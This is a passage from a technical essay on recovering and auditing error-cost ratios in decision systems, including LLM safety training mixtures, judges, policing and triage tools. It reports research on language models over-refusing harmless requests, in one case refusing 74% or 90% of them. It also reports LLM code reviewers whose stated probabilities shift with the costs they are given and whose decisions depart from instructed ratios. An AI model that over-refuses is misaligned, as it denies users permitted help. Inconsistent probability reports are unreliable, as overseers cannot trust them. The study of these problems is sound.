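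Earlier training also affects the balance, by an unknown amount. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, fine-tuned a model only on 600 to 1,800 harmful requests with safe responses. The training odds were therefore infinite, and a classifier would have refused everything. The model refused only 11% to 13% of harmless test requests, even though these were written to look harmful, probably because it had already learned from 52,000 ordinary instructions. With 2,400 harmful requests and a learning rate ten times as high, the false-refusal rate averaged 56% across five other tests.

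The wording of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) showed this by varying only the wording. Each training set had 1,024 ordinary examples and the same 256 harmful requests, so safety examples always made up 20% of the data.

| Response to the 256 harmful requests | Harmful requests answered by Llama 3.1 8B (two tests) | False refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | False refusals, Mistral 7B |
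|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement and explanation | 2% and 2% | 61% | 51% |
| Refusal statement only | 3% and 2% | 52% | 44% |
| Explanation only | 2% and 6% | 29% | 25% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4% and 5% | 20% | 17% |

The false-refusal figures include partial refusals and come from XSTest, a set of safe requests with dangerous-sounding words. The formula would give all four rows the same ratio. Kim and Kim conclude that training a model on stock refusal phrases makes it react to surface features of a request.

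Which harmless examples are used in training can matter more than how many there are. Xue and colleagues found that a model trained on refusals and about 22,000 general instructions still refused 90% of harmless test requests. Replacing the general instructions with 248 requests, made by removing the harmful part of the harmful examples, cut the refusal rate to 29%.

### Experiments that vary the mixture

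Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe the safety training of a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. In one round they greatly increased the number of refusal examples but kept only 200 general instructions. General instructions fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Restoring their share reduced over-refusal to 23.5%, and adding more examples of helpful answers reduced it to 11.8%.

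These rounds changed several things at once, so Menezes and colleagues ran a controlled scan. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers in every mix and varied only the amount of general data.

| General data in the mix | Refusals in the mix | Harmful requests not refused, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 0 | 11 |
| 20% | 68% | 0 | 5 to 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 0 | 5 |
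| 40% | 51% | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 1 | 4 |

(The refusal shares follow from the numbers of examples, and the 5 at 30% follows from a published combined score.)

The odds of a refusal in the training data fell sixfold from the first row to the last. A classifier's false refusals would have fallen at every step, but here they rose again at 60%. The rise was two requests, and each mix had one training run, so Menezes and colleagues accept that it could be chance. The drop from 11 to 2 is much harder to explain by chance.

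Li and colleagues varied both kinds of data and used larger tests, with 2,000 harmful and 500 harmless requests. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe response, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests refused. The columns give the number of training examples that looked harmful but weren't.

| Harmful examples | 600 harmless | 800 harmless | 1,000 harmless | 1,200 harmless | 1,400 harmless |
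|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.90 / 3.2 | 1.95 / 2.0 | 1.55 / 2.2 | 1.60 / 1.2 | 1.50 / 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 1.45 / 4.0 | 1.45 / 2.8 | 1.10 / 2.8 | 1.10 / 1.4 | 1.20 / 1.8 |
| 1,400 | 1.15 / 5.0 | 1.10 / 2.4 | 1.10 / 4.2 | 1.10 / 2.0 | 1.05 / 1.6 |

False refusals mostly fall from left to right, but in the bottom row they rise from 12 requests to 21 when the harmless examples increase from 800 to 1,000. More surprisingly, unsafe responses also tend to fall from left to right. Moving a cutoff can't reduce both errors, so the extra harmless examples must have helped the model tell the two kinds of request apart. Including harmless examples at all still increased unsafe responses, since the model trained on 1,000 harmful examples alone gave them only 1.00% of the time.

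More safety data can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chatbots on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses to harmful requests after this training, averaged over the tasks.

| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
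|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random sample | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals only, balanced across types of harm | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| DataRx selection | 13.7% | 4.3% |

DataRx favours harmful requests for which the model's own response is furthest from a refusal. Zhang and colleagues attribute the random sample's result to noisy examples in BeaverTails. Keeping only refusals removed most of the damage, so the random sample probably contained many examples that weren't refusals. If so, an auditor who counted every "safety example" as a refusal would overestimate the share of refusals.

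Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data added to a set of mathematics problems. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. But adding more BeaverTails data made models less safe, and adding more Aegis data sometimes did too, perhaps because the models overfitted to a few types of harm.

### What choosing one mixture over another reveals

An auditor who has error rates for several mixtures doesn't need the formula. Let m be the share of harmful requests a model answers and f the share of harmless requests it refuses. With a false refusal costing 1 and a harmful answer costing r, the average cost per request is

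π·r·m + (1 − π)·f

Suppose a developer chooses mixture A over mixture B, although A refuses more harmless requests, because it answers fewer harmful ones. If the developer wants the lowest total cost, then

r ≥ [(1 − π)/π] × (f_A − f_B) / (m_B − m_A)

Choosing B instead would turn this into an upper bound.

Li and colleagues chose 1,200 harmful and 1,200 harmless examples. Compared with 1,000 harmful and 1,400 harmless examples, this mixture lowers the unsafe-response rate by 0.40 percentage points and raises the false-refusal rate by 0.40 points, so r is at least (1 − π)/π. Using 1,400 of each would have lowered the unsafe-response rate by another 0.05 points and raised the false-refusal rate by another 0.2 points, so r is at most four times (1 − π)/π. No other mixture in the grid gives a tighter bound.

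| Assumed share of harmful requests | Lower bound on r | Upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 396 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 3,996 |

The upper bound depends on one harmful and one harmless request, so another training run could easily change it. Li and colleagues also liked the mixture because it was small and evenly split, which are reasons unrelated to the cost of errors.

The range depends on the test requests as much as on the base rate, because all the harmless ones were written to look harmful. If only one in 20 harmless requests looks harmful in real use, and the model never refuses the others, both bounds fall by a factor of 20. At 1 harmful request in 1,000, the range would then be 50 to 200.

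López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) made a more extreme choice in *Safety for Whom?*, where they trained the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. They call the trained model a blunt refusal machine. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, preferring the trained model on these figures means treating a harmful answer as at least 2,750 times as bad as a false refusal.

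They also trained on pairs of similar political requests, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. Preferring this version implies an r of at most about 6,900 at the same base rate, which hardly anyone would find restrictive.

### What averaged safety scores assume

Researchers often combine the two error rates into one score. A plain average ranks models the same way as balanced accuracy or Youden's index, so it implies the same cost ratio, (1 − π)/π. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful answer counts as much as 999 false refusals.

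Xue and colleagues rank models this way. They call their "Avg" a mean, but the published figures are sums, which give the same ranking. The last column below gives the total error cost for someone with a ratio of 100, if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

| Llama 3 version | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused | Published "Avg" | Cost per 1,000 requests at r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
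| Before safety training | 83.4% | 6.5% | 89.95 | 149 |
| Refusals and general instructions | 0.5% | 89.6% | 90.04 | 895 |
| Refusals and matched harmless requests | 4.4% | 28.5% | 32.90 | 289 |

The first two models score almost the same, although one refuses few harmful requests and the other refuses nearly everything. Someone whose ratio r is 100 should prefer the untrained model to the other two. The version with matched requests is better than the untrained model only if r is above about 280.

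That figure also depends on the harmless tests, which include many requests chosen because they look dangerous. On the mathematics problems and database queries alone, the version with matched requests refused about 3% and the untrained model refused 0.4%, which lowers the break-even ratio to about 35.

Li and colleagues and Menezes and colleagues use a harmonic mean instead. If a is the share of harmful requests handled safely and b the share of harmless requests answered, comparing the effects of one error of each kind gives

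r = [(1 − π)/π] × (b/a)²

The harmonic mean thus gives more weight to whichever rate is worse. For the main Llama model of Li and colleagues, a is 95.6% and b is 72.3%, so r is 571 when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. For the mix with 40% general data that Menezes and colleagues recommend, r is about 945.

Kim and Kim report an F1 score that treats answering as the positive class. This reverses the usual formula, so within the test set a harmful answer counts as F1/(2 − F1) false refusals. The Llama model trained only on explanations has an F1 of 0.77, so a harmful answer counts as 0.63 of a false refusal. Harmful requests are much rarer in real use than in the tests, so the same score would imply a far higher ratio there.

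López-Ávila and colleagues publish the two rates separately, which lets readers apply their own ratio.

### Why models with different error rates may share a cost ratio

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) audited 21 open-weight models. On the test set OR-Bench, the correlation between the false-refusal rate and the harmful-answer rate was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that how often a model refuses barely predicts how often it gives harmful answers. A cautious chatbot therefore may not come from a company that worries more about harm.

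That conclusion depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which does badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation is about −0.40, which suggests some trade-off, but 20 models are too few to be sure.

The next table shows four of the models, with the bounds on r that follow from their error rates if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

| Model | False refusals | Harmful answers | Range for r |
|---|---|---|---|
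| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 111 to 296,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 8 to 619,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.7 to 3,350 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 460 to 5,060 |

Any ratio between 460 and 3,350 fits all four. Qwen makes fewer errors of both kinds than Llama, so no error-cost ratio would justify Llama's extra refusals on these requests. Llama's weaker ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones explains them better.

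There is a trade-off between Qwen and DeepSeek, and preferring DeepSeek when both were available would imply an r of at most 18. This bound doesn't apply to DeepSeek's developers, who were not choosing between their model and Qwen. A developer does make this kind of choice when it picks among its own training mixtures.

The harmful-answer rates are also uncertain. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, whose results had a correlation of 0.99 for false refusals but only 0.36 for harmful answers. On ToxiGen, a hate speech test, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-answer rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. That difference alone changes the upper bound on r tenfold.

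Other comparisons give conflicting correlations. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and over-refusal, so its safer models usually refused more harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation between harmful compliance and over-refusal across 72 models, but strong negative correlations within the Claude (−0.89) and Gemini (−0.82) families, with seven models each. One would expect this pattern if related models are similarly able to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and differ mainly in their willingness to refuse.

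Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two properties. It assumes that harmful and harmless requests have normally distributed scores with the same spread. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′, and c is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint, so a lower c means more refusals. Since the slope of the ROC curve at the cutoff is then e^(d′c),

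r = [(1 − π)/π] × e^(−d′c)

Two models with the same c can therefore encode different ratios. If c is 0.4 and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, r is 548 for a model with a d′ of 1.5 and 301 for one with a d′ of 3.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured response bias (c) and discriminability in 13 models and found large differences in both. Some of the variation in c may reflect what developers wanted, but raw error rates combine that variation with differences in discriminability.

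They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Telling models to prioritise refusing unsafe requests, instead of answering directly, lowered the average c from 0.55 to 0.30. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. With a d′ of about 2.4, that change in c multiplies r by about 1.8. A ratio measured under one system prompt may therefore not hold under another, even with the same training data. These estimates assume normal curves, and three of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each.

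About a third of the responses in that experiment were requests for clarification, which the analysis counted as not refusing. *OR-Bench* (2024) calls refusal "a false binary", because a model can help with part of a request without giving the harmful part. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI began to train models on the safety of their responses instead of on whether to refuse or comply. A model trained this way was safer and more helpful than an earlier one. A partial answer has its own cost, as deferring does in systems that can defer, so a single ratio cannot describe how such a model decides.

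## Testing whether a recovered ratio can be trusted

The methods described so far can return a number even when a system has no single cost ratio, or when the number reflects something other than a judgment about harm. An auditor can usually detect these failures from the data.

### Two ratios from one miscalibrated model

Suppose a model assigns a 20% risk to a group of patients, 50% of whom actually have an emergency, and sends anyone at 20% or above to hospital. Calculating r from the model's probabilities gives 0.8/0.2 = 4, but calculating it from the outcomes gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, because at the boundary there is one needless visit for each emergency.

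Both ratios are correct, but they have different uses. The outcome-based ratio is the encoded ratio, so it determines whether the system is acceptable. The belief-based ratio would justify the same decisions if the model's probabilities were right, and it helps to locate a fault. If the hospital declares a ratio of 4, the cutoff is right and the probabilities need recalibrating. If it declares a ratio of 1, the current decisions are right because the errors in the cutoff and the probabilities cancel out. Recalibrating the model without moving the cutoff would then raise the encoded ratio to 4.

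This failure appears as a gap between the score at the cutoff and the share of positives among cases that score close to it. An overall calibration score can miss the gap, since most cases may lie far from the cutoff. Checking for it requires outcomes for cases just above and just below the cutoff. If 9 of 100 such patients have an emergency, r is 10.1, with a 95% interval from 5.2 to 20. If 36 of 400 do, the interval narrows to 7.2 to 14.2.

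Many systems reveal outcomes on only one side of the cutoff. Police learn whether a driver carried contraband only if they search the car, and a judge learns whether a defendant returns to court only if she releases him. The auditor then has to rely on the observed outcomes, randomize some decisions near the cutoff, or calculate bounds on the missing outcomes.

### Skill mistaken for preference

Two doctors who read similar X-rays may diagnose pneumonia at different rates because one worries more about missed cases, or because one is worse at reading X-rays. In the example below, 10% of patients have pneumonia and both doctors use an error-cost ratio of 9. Each doctor's readings follow one normal curve for sick patients and another for healthy ones. The average is higher for sick patients, by 1 standard deviation for the less skilled doctor and 3 for the more skilled one.

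| | Less skilled doctor | More skilled doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed, per 1,000 | 347 | 153 |
| Cases missed, of 100 | 31 | 7 |
| Actual r | 9 | 9 |
| r inferred from the number of diagnoses, if the analyst assumes a gap of 2 for both | 21 | 4.4 |

The first doctor diagnoses more patients than the second and also misses more cases. Two doctors on the same ROC curve cannot differ in that way, so an analyst who assumes equal skill would wrongly conclude that the first doctor fears missed cases almost five times as much as the second.

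In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found that American radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more of it. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in their diagnoses. To separate skill from preference, the study assumes that patients are assigned to radiologists more or less at random within a hospital. If one radiologist received harder cases, the method would underestimate that radiologist's skill. The study also assumes a specific statistical model, in which each radiologist applies a threshold to a noisy signal of the patient's condition.

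*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) develops a test of whether any cost ratio could explain a person's decisions if her predictions were accurate. Its example is bail in New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants based on the risk that they will fail to appear in court. Detention is the action, so r is the cost of releasing someone who would fail to appear divided by the cost of detaining someone who would appear.

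A judge with a threshold t detains people whose risk is above t and releases the rest. If her predictions are accurate, released defendants in every risk group fail to appear at a rate of at most t, and detained defendants would have failed to appear at a rate of at least t if released. The test checks whether any single t meets both conditions. For example, if 40% of the released defendants in a high-risk group fail to appear, while at most 25% of those detained in a low-risk group would have, t would have to be at least 40% and at most 25%, so no error-cost ratio fits her decisions. This can happen when a judge underreacts to evidence and treats everyone as close to average risk.

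Nobody observes whether detained defendants would have failed to appear, but because judges are assigned almost at random, we can calculate a maximum for how many would have. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of 100 similar defendants, and 18 fail to appear. At most, the other 10 would all have failed too, for a total of 28. If a stricter judge releases 70 of 100 such defendants and 14 fail to appear, then at most 28 − 14 = 14 of the 30 she detains would have failed, or 47%.

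*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) analyzes the decisions of the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. After a correction for multiple testing, no ratio could reconcile the decisions of at least 20% of the judges with accurate predictions, even if the ratio could vary with a defendant's race and age. The contradictions came from decisions about defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. Every judge passed when the test covered only the middle of the risk range.

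This result depends on an exclusion restriction, an assumption about which facts can change a judge's costs. The version above allows race and age to change her costs, while everything else can affect only her predictions. Rambachan proves that without such a restriction, or without limits on the missing outcomes, some set of preferences can explain any decisions. If judges are reluctant to detain people with certain family circumstances, and those people also fail to appear more often, the test could mistake leniency for bad prediction. It could also mistake a concern about new crimes for bad prediction, but when Rambachan and Ludwig counted re-arrests as well, the share of judges who failed the test rose to at least 64%.

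If a judge fails the test, the recovered threshold reflects both her preferences and her mistaken beliefs, so it shouldn't be reported as her weighting of the two harms.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoid estimating judges' preferences by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, the people she releases should commit as much misconduct as those the algorithm would release at that rate, so any difference reflects skill. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm at their own release rates, and overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The method must extrapolate from lenient judges to defendants whom others detained, and it assumes that judges' aim is to prevent misconduct.

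An auditor can make a simpler version of this comparison when outcomes are known on both sides of the cutoff. She uses a basic statistical model to select as many cases as the system acts on, then counts the positive cases in each set. If the basic model's set contains clearly more, no value of r makes the system's decisions optimal.

### Several ratios averaged into one

The right ratio can differ from case to case, as in Elkan's example of card payments of different sizes. Suppose a system uses a ratio of 19 for half its cases and 4 for the rest, so its thresholds are 5% and 20%. Across all cases, it acts on none below 5%, half of those between 5% and 20%, and all above 20%. A single threshold fitted to all the cases would fall somewhere in between, perhaps at 10%, which implies a ratio of 9 that the system never uses.

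If error costs differ between cases in a way the auditor hasn't accounted for, the share of cases acted on will show a flat stretch where a consistent system would show a sharp step. Random inconsistency can also blur the step, but it will change some decisions when the same cases are submitted twice, so the auditor should run that test first. She can then split the cases by features that might affect costs, such as payment size, and check whether each group has its own step.

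Mixed ratios matter most when they differ between groups of people. The economist Gary Becker's outcome test, a popular way to look for such differences, compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the police seem to search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how inferring a threshold from success rates can mislead. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone above 10%, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. Treating these success rates as thresholds would give error-cost ratios of 0.33 for white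 drivers and 1 for Black drivers, when the ratio for both groups is 9. Like the averages in a table of error counts, a success rate does not give the risk of a borderline case. This problem is called infra-marginality.

The direction of the bias can be wrong too. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, two different pairs of thresholds produce identical search and success rates:

| Group | Searched | Successful searches | Threshold and r, first explanation | Threshold and r, second explanation |
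|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 71% | 39% | 30% (2.3) | 30% (2.3) |
| Blue | 64% | 44% | 35% (1.9) | 25% (3.0) |

Officers require less evidence to search red drivers under the first explanation, and less to search blue drivers under the second. The two explanations differ in how widely risk varies among blue drivers, which neither rate measures.

The same difficulty affects medicine. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) explains that a higher share of positive tests among Black patients might mean that doctors tested them only on stronger evidence, or just that infection was more common among them. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows that noise can also make average results differ between two groups with identical distributions and a common threshold, if decisions about one group are less consistent.

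A threshold test estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together. In the version by Simoiu and colleagues, each combination of race and police department has three unknowns (the average risk, the spread of risk and the threshold) but only two observed rates (the search rate and the success rate). With 100 departments and four groups, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The test reduces the unknowns to 606 by assuming that each risk distribution depends on a race effect and a department effect, which add up on a suitable scale. Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and showed that infra-marginality can mislead the outcome test in practice.

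The answer still depends on the assumed shape of the distributions and on the assumption that all officers in a department use the same threshold for a given group. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) says that few practitioners have the statistical training to run the test properly.

Auditors can check a threshold test by fitting it separately to two periods in which risk should not differ, then comparing the estimated risk distributions. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, did this with records of police stops in New York around sunset, when darkness makes a pedestrian's race harder to see but the people on the street should be much the same. The daylight and darkness fits gave very different distributions, which suggests that the fits were unreliable. Yuan and Ye's own test forces the two distributions to be equal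 and the threshold in darkness to be no higher than in daylight. In simulations it detected more of the biased precincts, although its threshold estimates were less accurate. The simulated data obeyed both constraints, so the comparison favoured the new test.

### When staff time sets the cutoff

A fraud team that can review 1,000 payments a day will take the 1,000 with the highest scores. The cutoff is the lowest score among those 1,000, and it changes with the number of payments that arrive. The table uses the simulated model from the discussion of tuning metrics, in which 1% of cases are positive.

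| Payments per day | Frauds found | Genuine payments reviewed | r at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220 | 780 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 321 | 679 | 5.3 |
| 200,000 | 442 | 558 | 2.9 |

When the number of payments doubles, r falls by almost half, although nobody has changed their mind about fraud. The ratio here includes the price of a place in the queue. If each review uses staff time worth μ, measured in false positives, and a missed fraud costs r₀ false positives, reviewing a payment is worthwhile when

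p·r₀ > (1 − p) + μ

At the cutoff the two sides are equal, so μ = t·(r₀ + 1) − 1. Suppose the bank believes a missed fraud is 50 times as bad as a needless review. On a day with 100,000 payments the threshold is 15.9%, which gives μ = 7.1. The team is acting as if each place in the queue were worth about seven needless reviews. This figure is useful for deciding whether to hire more reviewers, but it gives little information about the harm of fraud.

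When capacity limits how many cases are flagged, that number stays nearly constant while the total number of cases varies. Estimating r separately for busy and quiet days is a way to check for this. If reviewers stop before the queue is full on quiet days, the cutoff on those days reflects a choice, and r can be estimated from it. If they always fill the queue and would review more if they could, the observed r is a lower bound on the ratio they would choose. This may have been true of Philadelphia's later forecasting tool.

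### Predicting decisions that the fit has not seen

Some systems have no stable ratio, but fitting can still produce a number for them. The auditor should therefore estimate the threshold from some decisions and use it to predict others. If the predictions are no better than always guessing the most common decision, the fitted ratio is not a useful description of the system.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine language models in this way. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would have the higher average result. Each task had 500 cases, and the researchers asked 16 separate questions about each one: three about how likely the event was and 13 that required a decision. They then used a statistical model to infer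 the language model's degree of belief in each case, a single number, from one set of answers and used that number to predict the other set.

For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models did considerably worse. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so an auditor can often ask them one question instead of 15.

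A model can rank cases well and still use the wrong threshold, which is also why AUROC carries no information about r. Smolin and Wilder therefore also instructed the models to use ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19. They stated each ratio in three equivalent ways: as a probability threshold, as relative costs of errors, or as a bet. They plotted fitted thresholds for three models, and the strongest of these, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds under all three wordings. The thresholds of weaker models depended on the wording and were often higher when the ratio was stated as a bet.

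These two tests can give different results. A model that always uses a 10% threshold, regardless of its instructions, has a stable ratio of 9. If a model's threshold changes between equivalent wordings, it has no single ratio, and an auditor should report one for each wording.

Reasoning adds another source of variation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times. About half the variation in the stated probabilities within a case came from differences between lines of reasoning. Decisions were generally easier to predict from a probability stated after the same line of reasoning as the decision. An auditor who elicits the probability and the decision separately should therefore repeat both and average the results.

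### Stated costs that change the probabilities

Changing the costs should move the threshold without changing the probability. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Policies Change Probabilities* with four language models that review code. They used 720 proposed software patches, two for each of 360 reported problems. One patch in each pair had passed its automated tests and the other had failed. The action is rejecting a patch, so a false negative is a bad patch that the reviewer accepts.

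In the main comparison, on 200 of the problems, each model was given the same patch and evidence twice. One prompt said that both errors were equally costly, and the other said that accepting a bad patch was ten times as costly as rejecting a good one. Each prompt also stated the matching threshold. The reported probability of failure changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average between the two prompts.

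Much of that movement is ordinary variation, because the answer also changes when the same prompt is repeated. After subtracting this variation, Kudum and colleagues found an effect of 2.0 to 6.8 points, which was clear for three models and too small to confirm for DeepSeek. The loss in the table below is the total error cost for each pair of patches at a ratio of 10, on a scale where rejecting everything would give a loss of 1.

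| Reviewer | Change in probability, in points | Change beyond repeat variation | Loss from the model's own decisions | Loss if code applies the threshold to the equal-cost probabilities | Highest r consistent with the model's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 | 2.0 | 2.55 | 1.13 | 3.9 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 2.48 | 1.01 | 4.0 |
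| GPT-5.5 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 3.74 | 1.08 | 2.7 |

The last column uses the upper bound from error counts, TN/FN. For a given loss above 1, this bound is highest when all the loss comes from accepting bad patches, and it then equals 10 divided by the loss. All four models were told to use a ratio of 10, but they encoded a lower one on these patches.

An auditor who took the probabilities and decisions from the same prompt would have missed this. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 followed the printed threshold in 88% to 98% of cases, judged by the probabilities they reported alongside their decisions. Suppose a reviewer reports a 20% risk under equal costs, then reports 8% and accepts the patch under the 10:1 costs. Accepting at 8% is consistent with a ratio r of 10, whose threshold is 9.1%, but accepting at 20% requires a threshold above 20%, so r would be below 4.

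This problem differs from miscalibration because a probability that depends on the costs needs a new correction for every cost ratio. One correction is enough for a model that always overstates risk by the same amount. A sign of the problem is that the probability changes more when the costs change than when the same prompt is repeated. Mistral showed a clearer sign when the evidence favoured the patch, reporting exactly the threshold printed in the prompt as its probability in 37 of 80 cases. It never reported that number in the matching cases where the prompt didn't contain it.

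Kudum and colleagues always changed the costs and the printed threshold together, so they can't tell which one moved the probabilities. They also tested a pipeline that prompts for the risk without mentioning costs and applies the threshold in code. It accepted 58% to 68% of patches at equal costs and none at 10:1. The pipeline follows the stated ratio, but a reviewer that rejects every patch is useless, and only more accurate probabilities would improve on that.

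### Training a model to follow a stated ratio

Small language models can choose the wrong action even when the correct one follows directly from the probability they have just given. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters decisions based on 20 public datasets, with five cost ratios from 0.1 to 10 and eight ways of describing the costs. When the models answered without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response, compared with half for a coin flip. Mentioning costs also shifted the probabilities they gave by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond sampling noise.

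The researchers then fine-tuned the models to keep their original probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. The shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points. Decisions also improved, and for five of the six models the error rate on unfamiliar subjects stayed within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. But when training had left out a whole type of cost description, such as bets and trades, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. An auditor should test a model with wordings unlike those in its training data, because a model that follows a ratio in a familiar format may not follow it in a new one.

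Yamin and colleagues also used a test that is easy to copy, replacing one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. A model that follows stated costs should then report that it can't decide. If it decides anyway, it must be using a ratio it wasn't given. Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85% and 99.7%.

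### A record an auditor could file

This example describes an imaginary hospital's telephone triage tool, which failed one check and whose ratio differs from the declared one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and action | Triage tool, version 3.2; the action is sending a caller to hospital |
| Population | 40,000 adult callers, March to August 2026 |
| Positive case | Emergency confirmed within seven days by hospital or death records |
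| Base rate | 2% (800 callers) |
| Cutoff | Score of 0.15, fixed in the software |
| Method | Share of emergencies among 400 callers who scored between 0.13 and 0.17 |
| Encoded ratio | 10.1 (36 emergencies in 400); 95% interval 7.2 to 14.2 |
| Ratio by the tool's own probabilities | 5.7 |
| Bounds from error counts | 4.9 to 225 (640 true positives, 3,136 false positives, 160 false negatives, 36,064 true negatives) |
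| Declared ratio | 20, set by the hospital's clinical board |
| Calibration | Failed: callers near the cutoff have a 9% risk, not 15%, so the auditor used outcomes |
| Skill | Passed: a simple regression that sent the same number of callers found 648 emergencies, against the tool's 640 |
| Mixed costs | Passed: 16 emergencies among 200 borderline callers under 65, and 20 among 200 older ones, a difference that chance could explain |
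| Capacity | Passed: no limit on the number sent, and a similar risk at the cutoff on busy and quiet days |
| Stability | Passed: 200 resubmitted cases all received the same decision; the tool doesn't accept instructions about costs |
| Finding | The tool gives a missed emergency about half the weight the board declared; a ratio of 20 requires acting at a true risk of 4.8% |
| Repeat the audit | After any change to the model, the cutoff or the mix of callers |
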